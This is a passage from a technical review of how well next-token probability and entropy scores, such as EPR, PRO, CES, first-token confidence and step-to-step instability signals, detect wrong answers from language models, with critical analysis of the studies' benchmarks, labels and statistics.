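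Suppose the reference is "Paris". "The capital is Paris" scores 0.40 and counts as right, but "The capital of France is the city of Paris" scores 0.20 and counts as wrong. If the reference is "in the year 1912", the false answer "in the year 1915" scores 0.75 and counts as right. A long correct answer is especially likely to be marked wrong when the reference is short. An uncertainty score that grows with length, such as the total surprisal, then does better on the benchmark because it ranks that answer as uncertain.

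Other studies use a second language model to judge whether the answer agrees with the reference. They use this judge only to test the score, which still needs just one generation.

### Averages over the whole answer

Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, test mean token entropy under the name Entropy Production Rate (EPR). They compute it from the $K$ most likely tokens at each step, where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most likely one:

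$$\text{EPR}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{t,k}\log_2 p_{t,k}$$

The base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats. The three-token answer has an EPR of 0.77 bits. Keeping only $K$ tokens usually loses very little entropy. In 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001. The sampler chose from only 50 tokens at each step, so leaving out that much probability would lose at most 0.002 bits.

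The test used $K=15$ and sampled answers at temperature 1. The multi-sample baseline, SelfCheckGPT, used ten more samples per question. WebQuestions, like TriviaQA, is a set of short factual questions.

| Model | TriviaQA, EPR | TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT | WebQuestions, EPR | WebQuestions, SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24B) | 0.746 | 0.790 | 0.625 | 0.593 |
| Falcon3 (10B) | 0.754 | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.658 |
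| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.652 | 0.650 |
| Ministral (8B) | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.654 | 0.662 |

EPR has the higher AUROC in six of the eight comparisons, though two of those leads are 0.003 or less. It takes about 80 microseconds to compute once the answer has been generated, while SelfCheckGPT took at least ten seconds. A supervised version of EPR, which learns a weight for each rank, did better than the plain average on every model and dataset.

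A language model, Gemma 3 12B, supplied the labels. Fifteen human annotators then checked 1,333 of them and agreed with 95.7%. The effect of the remaining errors is easy to estimate if they are random. When right and wrong answers are equally common and a share $e$ of the labels is flipped, a true AUROC of $A$ appears as

$$A_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(1-2e)(A-0.5)$$

With $e=0.043$, a true value of 0.80 would appear as 0.774. A judge that mislabels 15% of answers would lower it to 0.71, so differences of a few points between papers that use different judges mean little.

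Moslonka and colleagues also asked each model 50 questions about an 81-page financial report, with and without the relevant pages in the prompt. EPR distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.64 to 0.80 for SelfCheckGPT. These figures measure how well each method detects missing pages, not wrong answers. The EPR results suggest that entropy rises when the model lacks information, but a single report is limited evidence.

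EPR also raised false alarms when a model hesitated over style or sentence structure, particularly at the start of an answer.

### The total surprisal and its extension to several answers

Perplexity ranks answers by their mean surprisal, and G-NLL ranks them by the total. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared the two scores for five open-weight models with 2 to 40 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google). The total surprisal of the most likely answer had an average AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.646 for the mean. The total did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the three exceptions all involved Gemma-7B.

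This agrees with Aichberger and colleagues' finding on length normalisation. But the labels came from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3, which can favour scores that grow with length, so the labelling may explain part of the gap.

The paper's own estimator, PRO (for "probability only"), extends the total surprisal to several answers. The $K$ in its formula counts whole answers, not tokens. Let $p_1\ge p_2\ge\dots\ge p_K$ be the probabilities of the $K$ most likely answers to a question:

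$$\text{PRO}=-\ln p_K-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

The formula is a lower bound on the Shannon entropy over answers. Every answer outside the top $K$ has a probability of at most $p_K$, so its surprisal is at least $-\ln p_K$. Replacing each of these surprisals with $-\ln p_K$ cannot raise the average, and collecting terms gives PRO. For the two-token model with answer probabilities of 0.36, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.04, PRO is 1.02 nats with $K=1$, 1.14 with $K=2$ or $3$, and 1.22, the exact entropy, with $K=4$.

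With $K=1$, PRO is the surprisal of the most likely answer. Any larger $K$ requires more than one generation, and Nguyen and colleagues produce ten candidates per question with a form of beam search. PRO is therefore a multi-sample method by the definition used here, although it never compares the answers' meanings. The bound also requires the $K$ most likely of all possible answers, and a search that returns ten candidates may miss some of them.

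The number of answers PRO keeps varies by question, because it discards candidates with a probability below a threshold $\alpha$. The researchers tuned $\alpha$ for each model and dataset on about 100 labelled examples, and the tuned values range from 0.05 to 0.90. Two different answers can't both have a probability above 0.5, so a threshold higher than that leaves at most one answer, and PRO becomes the ordinary surprisal. The threshold is above 0.5 in five of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, where the AUROCs of the two scores differ by at most 0.002.

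PRO's AUROC averaged 0.739 over all 15 combinations, 0.024 higher than the average for the surprisal of the top answer. About two-thirds of that gain comes from Llama2-13B on TriviaQA and on SciQ, where PRO's AUROC was almost 0.12 higher in each case. Among the multi-sample baselines, semantic entropy averaged 0.618 and semantic density, which also compares the meanings of sampled answers, averaged 0.709.

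The bound gets tighter as $K$ grows, but a closer estimate of the entropy evidently doesn't always detect errors better. On TriviaQA, Gemma-2B's AUROC fell from 0.806 with one answer to 0.788 with ten. Llama2-13B's rose from 0.684 to 0.806, but it had already reached 0.795 with two answers. If entropy over answers were the best predictor of errors, keeping all ten candidates should work best, so the Gemma-2B result fits the theoretical argument for using only the probability of the top answer.

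### The Calibrated Entropy Score

The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) of Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combines the mean and the maximum token entropy. It first needs a reference distribution, built by pooling the token entropies from answers known to be right. $\hat F_0(h)$ is the share of those tokens with an entropy of $h$ or less. For an answer with mean entropy $\bar h$ and maximum entropy $h_{\max}$,

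$$\text{CES}=\sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Suppose 80% of the reference tokens have an entropy of at most 0.54 nats and 95% have at most 1.01. The three-token answer has a mean entropy of 0.54 and a maximum of 1.01, so its CES is $\sqrt{0.80\times0.95}\approx0.87$.

The paper presents this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the answer's token entropies come from the same distribution as those of right answers. If CES exceeds a threshold, the test rejects the null hypothesis and flags the answer as a likely error. The false positive rate, the chance of flagging a right answer with $n$ tokens, has an upper bound:

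$$\text{false positive rate}\le\exp\left(\frac{-2n(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\ln d)^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the mean token entropy of right answers, $\mu$ is a higher value that sets the threshold, and $d$ is the vocabulary size. A similar bound applies to missed errors, and both bounds shrink exponentially as answers get longer.

The guarantee is too weak to be useful for short answers. With ten tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and $\mu$ set 0.2 nats above $\mu_0$, the bound allows the test to flag up to 99.4% of correct answers. The bound falls to 5% at about 5,000 tokens. If the entropies are computed from the top 20 log-probabilities, $d$ becomes 20 and the bound falls to 5% at about 340 tokens, which is still far more than the median answer length of 4 to 15 tokens in the paper's question-answering data.

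The proof also assumes that the token entropies within an answer are independent draws from one distribution. To check this, Villani and colleagues measured the correlation between neighbouring entropies in 18,705 answers. The median was only 0.06, and about four-fifths of the answers fell within the range expected of independent draws. But that range is wide for short answers (−0.62 to 0.62 with ten tokens), so the check could miss substantial dependence. It also can't detect differences in average entropy between questions, because the correlation measures variation around each answer's own mean.

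A simulation confirmed the bounds, with both error rates below 0.1% at 1,000 tokens. But it drew the entropies for its artificial answers independently from a pool, which guarantees that the assumption holds. Even these answers had error rates of roughly 30% to 40% at around ten tokens.

The main benchmark covers ten models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4.1, and eight datasets of general, biomedical, reading-comprehension and arithmetic questions. Across the 80 combinations of model and dataset, CES has a median AUROC of 0.653, while perplexity and mean entropy both have 0.652. AUROC varies much more between combinations than between scores, from 0.499 for Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions to 0.792 for Llama-3-8B on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems.

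The figures for perplexity and mean entropy are identical to three decimals in all 80 combinations. The two formulas normally rank answers differently, so the match suggests that the code computed the same quantity twice. The comparison therefore probably includes one simple baseline instead of two.

CES beats that baseline by 0.007 on the paper's paired comparison, consistently enough to be statistically significant. But Villani and colleagues used the same 500 or so answers per combination to build the reference distribution and to measure the AUROC. They also compared 44 variants of the formula on the same 80 combinations and found theirs the best. A lead this small might not hold on new data.

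The reference distribution appears to contribute little to the ranking. A version of CES that pools all answers, right and wrong, has the same median AUROC. Contaminating half of the reference with tokens from wrong answers changed the median by 0.0002. Both results make sense if the mean and the maximum determine the ranking and $\hat F_0$ only puts them on a common scale. They also mean that CES needs no labelled answers in practice.

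The paper also argues that the shape of the entropy distribution is informative beyond its mean. It compared pooled token entropies from right answers with those from wrong answers using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions. The difference was significant in 72 of the 80 combinations. Subtracting each group's mean, which leaves only differences in shape, raised this to all 80.

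Subtracting the mean can create such a difference, though, because many tokens have an entropy near zero. Suppose that 60% of tokens are at zero in both groups, and the mean is 0.2 nats for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Before the subtraction, the gap between the cumulative distributions can't exceed 0.4. Afterwards, the zero-entropy tokens sit at −0.2 in one group and −0.3 in the other, and the gap is at least 0.6. The increase from 72 to 80 is consistent with this effect. Scoring each answer by a Kolmogorov-Smirnov comparison with the reference, which uses the whole shape of the distribution, gave a median AUROC of only 0.555, probably in part because the comparison also penalises answers with unusually low entropy.

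Among 17 methods, CES had an average rank of 6.29, where lower is better, and perplexity had 8.20. The best multi-sample method, a variant of kernel language entropy, had 6.16, but its difference from CES isn't statistically significant. With GPT-4o-mini, asking the model whether its answer was true beat CES on seven of the eight datasets.

### The first token of the answer

*The First Token Knows* takes the opposite approach to averaging and uses the entropy at one step. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, skip any whitespace, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" and take the distribution at the first content-bearing token of a greedy answer. They keep the $K$ most likely candidates, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

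$$\varphi_{\text{first}}=1-\frac{H}{\ln K}$$

The result is 1 when one candidate has all the probability and 0 when all $K$ are equally likely. For the three-token answer with $K=4$, it is $1-0.17/1.39\approx0.88$. The same formula gives 0.27 at the second step, so first-token confidence misses the only step where the model nearly chose a different token. A model could produce these values if it gave "John" a high probability as a president's first name but split the next token's probability mainly between "Adams" and "Tyler".

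The score works when the first token determines most of the answer, and it works best for short answers that start with the requested name or place. If a model asked who wrote *Hamlet* begins with "William", "Shakespeare" is almost certain to follow, so the uncertainty about the whole answer is close to the uncertainty about its first token.

The test ran three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works. With $K=100$, first-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers and 0.700 for confidence that the model stated in words. In a paired test on the same questions, first-token confidence significantly outperformed semantic agreement in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Gabriel and Wang therefore describe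 first-token confidence as matching semantic agreement, with about one-eleventh of the computation for generation.

The two scores contain much of the same information. Their correlation was between 0.54 and 0.76, and combining them raised the AUROC by 0.021 on average. The largest gain was 0.045, for Mistral on TriviaQA, so sampling still helps in some cases.

First-token confidence correlated weakly with answer length, between −0.11 and −0.25. If wrong answers are often longer, a score could separate them from right ones merely by tracking length. On PopQA, the correlation almost vanished after controlling for whether the answer was right. On TriviaQA, about −0.18 remained for two of the models, which suggests that their first-token confidence is somewhat sensitive to length itself.

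The comparison omits perplexity, total surprisal and mean entropy, so it doesn't establish that the first token is better than the whole trace. The first token's lead over semantic agreement was also smaller on TriviaQA (0.016) than on PopQA (0.036), and Gabriel and Wang say that TriviaQA answers are longer and more varied in wording. In a long answer, the first content-bearing token might belong to an introduction, and the requested fact might come a paragraph later. High entropy at the start could then reflect a choice of opening, and Moslonka and colleagues saw the most false alarms from style at the start of answers.

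### A prefix, a few tokens or only the prompt

How much of the answer a score needs is a question that Zhu and colleagues test directly. Their token score $u_t$ measures the overall size of the largest positive logits at step $t$, and the answer's score averages the $M$ highest values so far:

$$U=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t\in\text{top }M}u_t$$

Generation stops early if the set of top $M$ tokens hasn't changed for $W$ steps. The score requires raw logits, so black-box access is not enough, but the question of how much text to observe applies to any static score.

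This method treats larger logits as a sign of uncertainty, whereas LogTokU treats them as evidence that the model knows the answer. For Gemma and Qwen models on emrQA, a set of questions about medical records, the least accurate tenth of answers had larger logits than the most accurate tenth, which contradicts LogTokU's premise. For a small Llama 3 model, the two groups had nearly the same logits, and the method's score worked poorly.

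Stopping early barely lowered the AUROC, but it also saved only a few tokens. With Qwen3.5-4B, the AUROC on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, was 0.791 after an average of 16.3 tokens and 0.793 after all 19.4. On NewsQA, which asks about news articles, it was 0.750 after 11.7 tokens and 0.751 after 15.7. With the suggested settings of $M=5$ and $W=10$, generation can't stop before the fifteenth token, so many of these answers would end on their own first. Stopping early also saves computation only if the developer discards the answer, because a user who is going to read it needs the rest.

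The number of useful tokens depended on the dataset. One to five tokens worked best on NewsQA and three to ten on CoQA, in both cases often from a short prefix. On emrQA the best range was 20 to 50. Qwen's answers there averaged only 43 tokens, so the best score was sometimes an average over nearly the whole answer. The researchers attribute the higher range to uncertainty in medical answers being spread over many specialised terms.

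The early-stopping score had mixed results against multi-sample baselines. On NewsQA, it was slightly below semantic entropy (0.761) and a self-consistency method (0.766). On emrQA, it reached 0.770 after 38 tokens, compared with 0.667 after 430 tokens for semantic entropy.

The last experiment estimates uncertainty from the prompt, without generating an answer. A small neural network, MetaUE, takes a numerical representation of the prompt from a pretrained text encoder and is trained to predict the logit score that the answer would get. For Qwen3.5-4B, its AUROC was 0.72 on CoQA, 0.72 on NewsQA and 0.73 on emrQA. A version trained on CoQA transferred well to NewsQA (0.72), but one trained on emrQA reached only 0.58 on CoQA.

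MetaUE doesn't take the answer as input, so it can't detect mistakes in it and can only learn which questions tend to be hard for the model. It still reaches an AUROC above 0.7 because the benchmark mostly compares wrong answers to some questions with right answers to others. This is a weakness in the benchmark design, since a score can do well by recognising hard questions even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Comparing only answers to the same question, with several answers for each, would remove that advantage.

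### Labels, answer length and probabilities

The choice of label can change which method wins. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed their AUROCs for Gemma-7B on SciQ with stricter and looser ROUGE-L cut-offs:

| Score | Cut-off 0.1 | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the top answer | 0.726 | 0.755 | 0.823 |
| PRO | 0.757 | 0.787 | 0.832 |
| Semantic density | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.750 |
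| Semantic entropy | 0.628 | 0.622 | 0.636 |

Only the labels differ between columns, not the answers or their scores, yet the surprisal of the top answer goes from performing slightly worse than semantic density to performing 0.07 better. More long answers count as wrong under a stricter cut-off, so a bias towards length-dependent scores could explain part of the rise.

Answer length also limits the conclusions, because none of these tests covers essays or reports. The closest is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models solve step by step, for which Villani and colleagues allowed up to 256 tokens. On GSM8K, CES had an AUROC of 0.505 for Falcon-7B and 0.769 for GPT-4.1. Because these results vary so widely, the short-answer results are a poor guide to how well a static score would work on longer reasoning.

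A high AUROC doesn't make a score a calibrated probability of being right, even if the score lies between 0 and 1, as several of these do. First-token confidence in the three-token answer rises from 0.88 with $K=4$ to 0.96 with $K=100$, although the distribution is the same. The "calibrated" in Calibrated Entropy Score refers to the reference distribution, not to observed accuracy.

Villani and colleagues describe CES as comparable across models and tasks without a new threshold for each, but error rates in their own data range from 4% to 78%. Suppose that one threshold flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones everywhere. A flagged answer would then be wrong 93% of the time where 78% of answers are wrong, but only 14% of the time where 4% are wrong. Gabriel and Wang recommend setting the threshold separately for each domain, which requires some labelled answers from that domain even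 when computing the score does not.

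## Trace studies: how the next-token distribution shifts from step to step

Static scores ignore the order of the steps, so they can't show whether the model's predictions changed abruptly partway through generation. Chen and colleagues look for such changes, and treat a large shift between consecutive distributions combined with high entropy as a sign that the model's reasoning has become incoherent. Their paper is a trace study, which records the distributions during ordinary generation and relates their features to correctness. Like a benchmark test, it can show that these features correlate with errors, but not what causes the errors.

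### The instability signal

The calculation needs only the log-probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so it works with black-box access:

1. At each step $t$, rescale the 50 probabilities to add up to 1, and call the result $\tilde p_t$.
2. Merge the token lists of steps $t-1$ and $t$. A token that is missing from one step's list gets a probability of zero at that step (zero-padding).
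3. Compute the shift $D_t=\text{JSD}(\tilde p_t,\tilde p_{t-1})$ over the merged list, and the token entropy $H_t$ of $\tilde p_t$.
4. Add the two: $I_t=D_t+\lambda H_t$, with $\lambda=1$.
5. Score the whole trace by its peak, $S=\max_t I_t$, which the paper calls instability strength.

Chen and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 1 in advance, to avoid choosing a value that happened to suit their data. A program needs to store only the previous step, so it can update the score while the model is still generating text.

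The two terms have very different ranges. Entropy over 50 tokens can reach $\ln 50\approx3.91$ nats, while JSD cannot exceed 0.69 and is often close to that, because the likely tokens usually differ between neighbouring positions.

Suppose a model is writing "16 − 7 = 9 eggs". Just before the result, it gives "9" a probability of 0.98, and "8" and "10" 0.01 each. At the next step, it gives "eggs" 0.97, "left" 0.02 and "dozen" 0.01. The model is confident and correct at both steps, with entropies of 0.11 and 0.15 nats, but the JSD between them is 0.69 because they share no candidates. A little overlap would barely lower it. If the only candidates were "9" and "eggs", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 at one step and the reverse at the next, the JSD would still be 0.64.

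| Two consecutive steps | JSD | Entropy at the later step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, then confident about a different token | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Confident, then split evenly between four new tokens | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Split evenly between the same four tokens twice | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The confident pair and the pair that ends in a four-way split have the same JSD, so their sums differ only because their entropies differ. JSD can affect the sum only when consecutive steps share likely tokens, as in the last row.

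Since $D_t$ lies between 0 and $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), a trace's score $S$ lies between its peak entropy and its peak entropy plus 0.69. If the peak entropies of two traces differ by more than 0.69 nats, $S$ therefore ranks them in the same order as peak entropy does. If JSD is close to 0.69 at almost every step, $S$ is roughly the peak entropy plus a constant, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the AUROC.

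### From distributions to hidden states

Chen and colleagues support the use of JSD with a theorem that links it to the model's internal state. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state from which the model computes its logits at step $t$. Then

$$\text{JSD}(p_t,p_{t-1})\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa_t^2\,\sigma_W^2}{8}\,\lVert h_t-h_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

The constant $\sigma_W$ is the smallest change in the logits that a one-unit change in the hidden state can cause, ignoring any shift common to all logits, which the softmax cancels. The constant $\kappa_t$ is the minimum sensitivity of the probabilities to changes in the logits along the straight line between the two steps' logits. The proof chains three inequalities: a change in the hidden state forces a change in the logits, which forces a change in the probabilities, which forces a minimum JSD.

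The theorem assumes that $\sigma_W$ is above zero, meaning that every relevant change in the hidden state changes the probabilities. Chen and colleagues call this a strong local condition that may fail in general. They also note that $\kappa_t$ approaches zero when the model is nearly certain of the next token.

For every distribution over a large vocabulary, $\kappa_t$ is tiny. Raising the logit of one very unlikely token and lowering that of another hardly changes any probability, so $\kappa_t$ can't exceed the average of the two smallest probabilities. With 100,000 tokens, that average is at most 0.00001, so $\kappa_t^2/8$ is at most about $10^{-11}$. The bound is true but guarantees almost no divergence. The paper's version for top-50 lists requires every probability to be positive, but zero-padding sets some to zero whenever the two lists differ.

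Another problem is that the inequality implies only that a large change in the hidden state produces at least some JSD. Reading a spike in JSD as evidence of a large change in the hidden state requires the converse. Even the converse wouldn't link the spike to faulty reasoning, because the hidden state also has to change when a model correctly moves from a number to a noun. Chen and colleagues say they use the theory only as intuition and set no thresholds from it, so the case for the signal depends on the experiments.

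### Results on two full test sets

The largest runs cover six instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They use all 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several supplied passages.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K AUROC, whole trace | GSM8K AUROC, first 50 steps | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC, whole trace |
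|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43% | 0.673 | 0.615 | 48% | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71% | 0.687 | 0.618 | 63% | 0.662 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 0.692 | 0.598 | 70% | 0.675 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30% | 0.714 | 0.654 | 41% | 0.568 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42% | 0.643 | 0.565 | 54% | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 0.644 | 0.581 | 68% | 0.654 |

Every AUROC is above chance, and when Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five equal groups by $S$, accuracy fell from group to group. The AUROC rises with model size in both families on HotpotQA, but not on GSM8K. The HotpotQA prompt asks for a short, direct answer, so those traces contain little reasoning. Restricting the score to the first 50 steps left the HotpotQA AUROC unchanged to three decimals for five of the six models, which suggests that nearly all the peaks came within the first 50 tokens.

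The score doesn't need all 50 candidate tokens at each step. On the full GSM8K set, using 20 or 100 instead changed the AUROC by at most 0.012. In a smaller run with Llama-3.2-1B, cutting the number from 50 to 10 lowered the AUROC more, from 0.657 to 0.626.

Length could explain the performance of any score based on a maximum, because longer solutions have more chances to reach a high value. Chen and colleagues address this with the fixed window of 50 steps, which gives long and short solutions nearly the same number of chances. With the window, the GSM8K AUROC falls by 0.06 to 0.09 but stays above 0.5 for all six models, so length can't be the whole explanation. The drop could mean that later steps contain useful evidence or that length was inflating the score. The window removes both at once, so this test can't separate them.

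### Controls on the change signal

High AUROCs for $S$ don't show that changes between steps predict errors, because $S$ also includes entropy. Chen and colleagues tested the components separately on 300 GSM8K problems that Llama-3.2-1B answered with greedy decoding. They also recomputed the signal after shuffling each trace's distributions and, separately, after shuffling the already computed values of $I_t$.

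| Score | AUROC, whole trace | AUROC, first 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of JSD plus entropy | 0.657 | 0.664 |
| Peak entropy | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| Largest change in entropy between neighbours | 0.563 | 0.544 |
| Peak JSD | 0.511 | 0.418 |
| Peak of JSD plus entropy, distributions shuffled | 0.652 | 0.641 |
| Peak of JSD plus entropy, finished values shuffled | 0.657 | 0.617 |

Peak JSD alone performs close to chance, and adding it to entropy raises the AUROC by 0.007. The run had about 37 right answers and 263 wrong ones, which make roughly 9,700 pairs, so the gain amounts to about 70 more pairs ranked correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the combined score's AUROC is 0.553 to 0.756.

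Shuffling the distributions is the more informative control because it destroys the relation between neighbouring steps, which JSD is supposed to measure. Yet the AUROC drops by only 0.005, as we would expect from the worked example. Neighbouring distributions usually favour different tokens, and so do distributions from random places in an answer, so JSD is near its ceiling before and after the shuffle. The shuffle only reorders the entropies, and the maximum doesn't depend on order. For the same reason, the other shuffle can't affect the whole-trace score.

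Chen and colleagues noticed that peak JSD was almost constant across traces and suggest truncation as a plausible cause, since top-50 lists with little overlap raise the divergence. They consider entropy necessary alongside peak JSD to restore the signal. Truncation may contribute, but the two-candidate example reached 0.64 without it, so recording the full vocabulary would probably not help much. Taking the maximum makes the saturation worse, because one pair of adjacent steps with confident predictions is enough to bring a trace's peak JSD close to 0.69.

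In the first 50 steps, peak JSD has an AUROC of 0.418, meaning right answers tended to have slightly higher peaks than wrong ones. With so few right answers, this difference may be due to chance.

The fixed-window score does depend on order, and Chen and colleagues take the drop in its AUROC from 0.664 to 0.641 after shuffling as evidence that temporal organisation matters. But shuffling also turns the score into the peak over 50 steps drawn from anywhere in the answer. The drop could therefore mean that early entropy is more informative than entropy elsewhere, regardless of how entropy changes between neighbouring steps. The drop is also small, about the same as the 0.024 difference in AUROC between the two shuffles, which both amount to picking 50 steps at random.

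On this evidence, $S$ is nearly the same measure as peak entropy, a static score. These controls cover one small model on 300 problems, and the full-set results don't include peak entropy, so JSD could still contribute more for other models.

### Early peaks and late peaks

The trace can also be used to locate the peak in instability, which by definition depends on the order of the steps. Chen and colleagues divide the step at which $I_t$ peaks by the length of the answer. They call instability corrective if the model then stabilises and answers correctly, and destructive if it doesn't. They expect early peaks to be mostly corrective. To test this, they recorded full-vocabulary distributions for 100 GSM8K answers from Llama-3.2-1B.

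| Position of the peak | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57 | 26 | 46% |
| Second quarter | 29 | 10 | 34% |
| Second half | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Only 14 answers peaked late, and 2 of them were right. One more right answer would have raised their accuracy from 14% to 21%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 43%. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference in accuracy between answers that peaked in the first quarter and those that peaked in the second half. Chen and colleagues tried nine pairs of cut-offs, and answers with early peaks were more accurate with all of them, by 23 to 41 percentage points. The result therefore doesn't depend on the exact cut-off, but all nine comparisons use the same 100 answers, so they don't show that it would recur in new data.

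Their explanation is that a model needs some number of steps to recover from a disruption. They formalise this by assuming that a model answers correctly with probability at most $\delta$ if it returns to sound reasoning with fewer than $\tau$ steps left. Their theorem, that late corrections succeed with probability at most $\delta$, restates this assumption.

They anticipate the objection that a late peak leaves no time to recover, so they locate the peak within the first 50 steps only. Accuracy was 54% for peaks in the first quarter of that window (13 answers), 47% in the second quarter (34 answers) and 28% in the second half (53 answers). Earlier peaks still had higher accuracy, with more answers in the late group. This fits the recovery explanation less well than it seems to, because a peak at step 30 of a 100-token solution leaves 70 tokens in which to recover, yet accuracy is lower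 there too.

A simpler explanation is that the opening of a solution often has high entropy because the model could begin in many ways, as Moslonka and colleagues saw with false alarms at the start of answers. If nothing later exceeds that harmless peak, the reasoning probably went smoothly and there was nothing to recover from. A higher peak later means that some step was more uncertain than the choice of opening. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) is consistent with this. It slid a fixed-size window along confidence traces from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. Windows nearer the end, where uncertainty is more likely to concern the answer itself, generally separated right from wrong answers better.

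The claim that timing matters even when peaks are equally high has less support. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with representative traces scaled to similar heights, but their accuracy comparison groups answers only by the peak's position, so late peaks might also be higher.

At the peak step, Chen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely tokens with the ten from the step before. They measured turnover, which is one minus the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. Turnover averaged 82% in right answers and 84% in wrong ones, and they interpret the difference as "chaotic" switching in wrong answers. But both averages correspond to about three shared tokens out of ten, and they differ by roughly a third of a token. The gap in log-probability between the top two candidates fell more in right answers (1.82 nats) than in wrong ones (1.05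 nats), so right answers moved more suddenly from a clear favourite to a near tie.

### Truncated answers, few right answers and a reversal

Llama-3.2-1B solved only 12% of the 300 problems used for the controls, against 43% of the full test set. The 128-token limit on generation in the main experiments is a plausible cause. The scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, so if the limit cut a solution off, the program would have scored an intermediate result and usually marked it wrong. Some solutions would then have counted as errors only because they were long. Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost the same accuracy on the 300 problems (43%) as on the full set (42%), so the limit can't have hurt every model equally. It may have hurt Llama more because Llama writes longer solutions.

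The fixed window makes the scores comparable across lengths, but some answers are still mislabelled because a truncated solution counts as wrong. A hard problem could easily cause both high entropy in the first 50 steps and a solution that runs past the cap.

The small runs are also imprecise because they have so few right answers. For Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC of $S$ was 0.657 at temperature 0, 0.667 at 0.3 and 0.741 at 0.7. The 95% intervals at 0 and 0.7 overlap (0.553 to 0.756 and 0.636 to 0.834), so the apparent improvement with temperature could be noise. The full-set runs are much better evidence that $S$ predicts errors.

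On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, the relation reversed. For 300 questions answered by Llama-3.2-1B, $S$ had an AUROC of 0.054, meaning that right answers almost always had higher instability than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to confident errors, which they call "stable-but-wrong" answers. A trace study can't isolate the causes of such errors. They also point out that right answers were extremely rare under their scoring. The model got eight questions right (2.7%), while random guessing among four options would get about 25%. Accuracy this far below guessing suggests that the labels mostly measured format. The scoring compared the first line of the output with the reference, so a reply that opened by restating the question would count as wrong whichever option it chose. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about logical reasoning, but it shows that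 developers can't assume high $S$ indicates an error on a new task or output format.

Chen and colleagues state that the signal is a diagnostic, not a confidence score, calibration method, hallucination detector or verifier. This is a fair limit on its use. They also argue that two answers with similar average entropy can have very different instability profiles. That argument doesn't settle whether the diagnostic detects anything beyond uncertainty, because the static score that matches it most closely is peak entropy, not average entropy.

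### Measuring change between comparable distributions

Measuring the change in entropy is one way to avoid the problem with neighbouring tokens, because entropy doesn't depend on which tokens are likely. *EDIS* (2026) counts abrupt changes along the entropy curve. *REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the change in entropy with its level in 9,951 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 500 competition mathematics problems, about 20 per problem. This sample was much larger than Chen and colleagues' controls, and the entropies were computed from the full vocabulary.

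| Score | Average for right answers (nats) | Average for wrong answers (nats) | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak entropy | 3.15 | 3.79 | 0.677 (0.660–0.694) |
| Largest rise in entropy between neighbours | 1.91 | 2.66 | 0.724 (0.711–0.736) |
| Mean entropy | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.746 (0.731–0.760) |

The largest rise predicts errors better than the peak does. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for the largest change in either direction, which scored 0.563 against the peak's 0.650. The larger sample deserves more weight, although the models and problems also differ. The rise may do better because the first token of an answer has no predecessor, so uncertainty about how to begin can set the peak but not the largest rise. Mean entropy still did best, and it contains no information about order. Length also affects it less than the other two measures, since both are maxima.

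Ding and colleagues had 20 answers per problem, so they could compare right and wrong answers to the same question. This rules out the possibility that entropy merely identifies hard questions. Among the 463 problems with both kinds of answer, wrong answers had the higher mean entropy on 88%. They made this comparison only for the mean, so it isn't known whether the largest rise in entropy is also usually greater for wrong answers.

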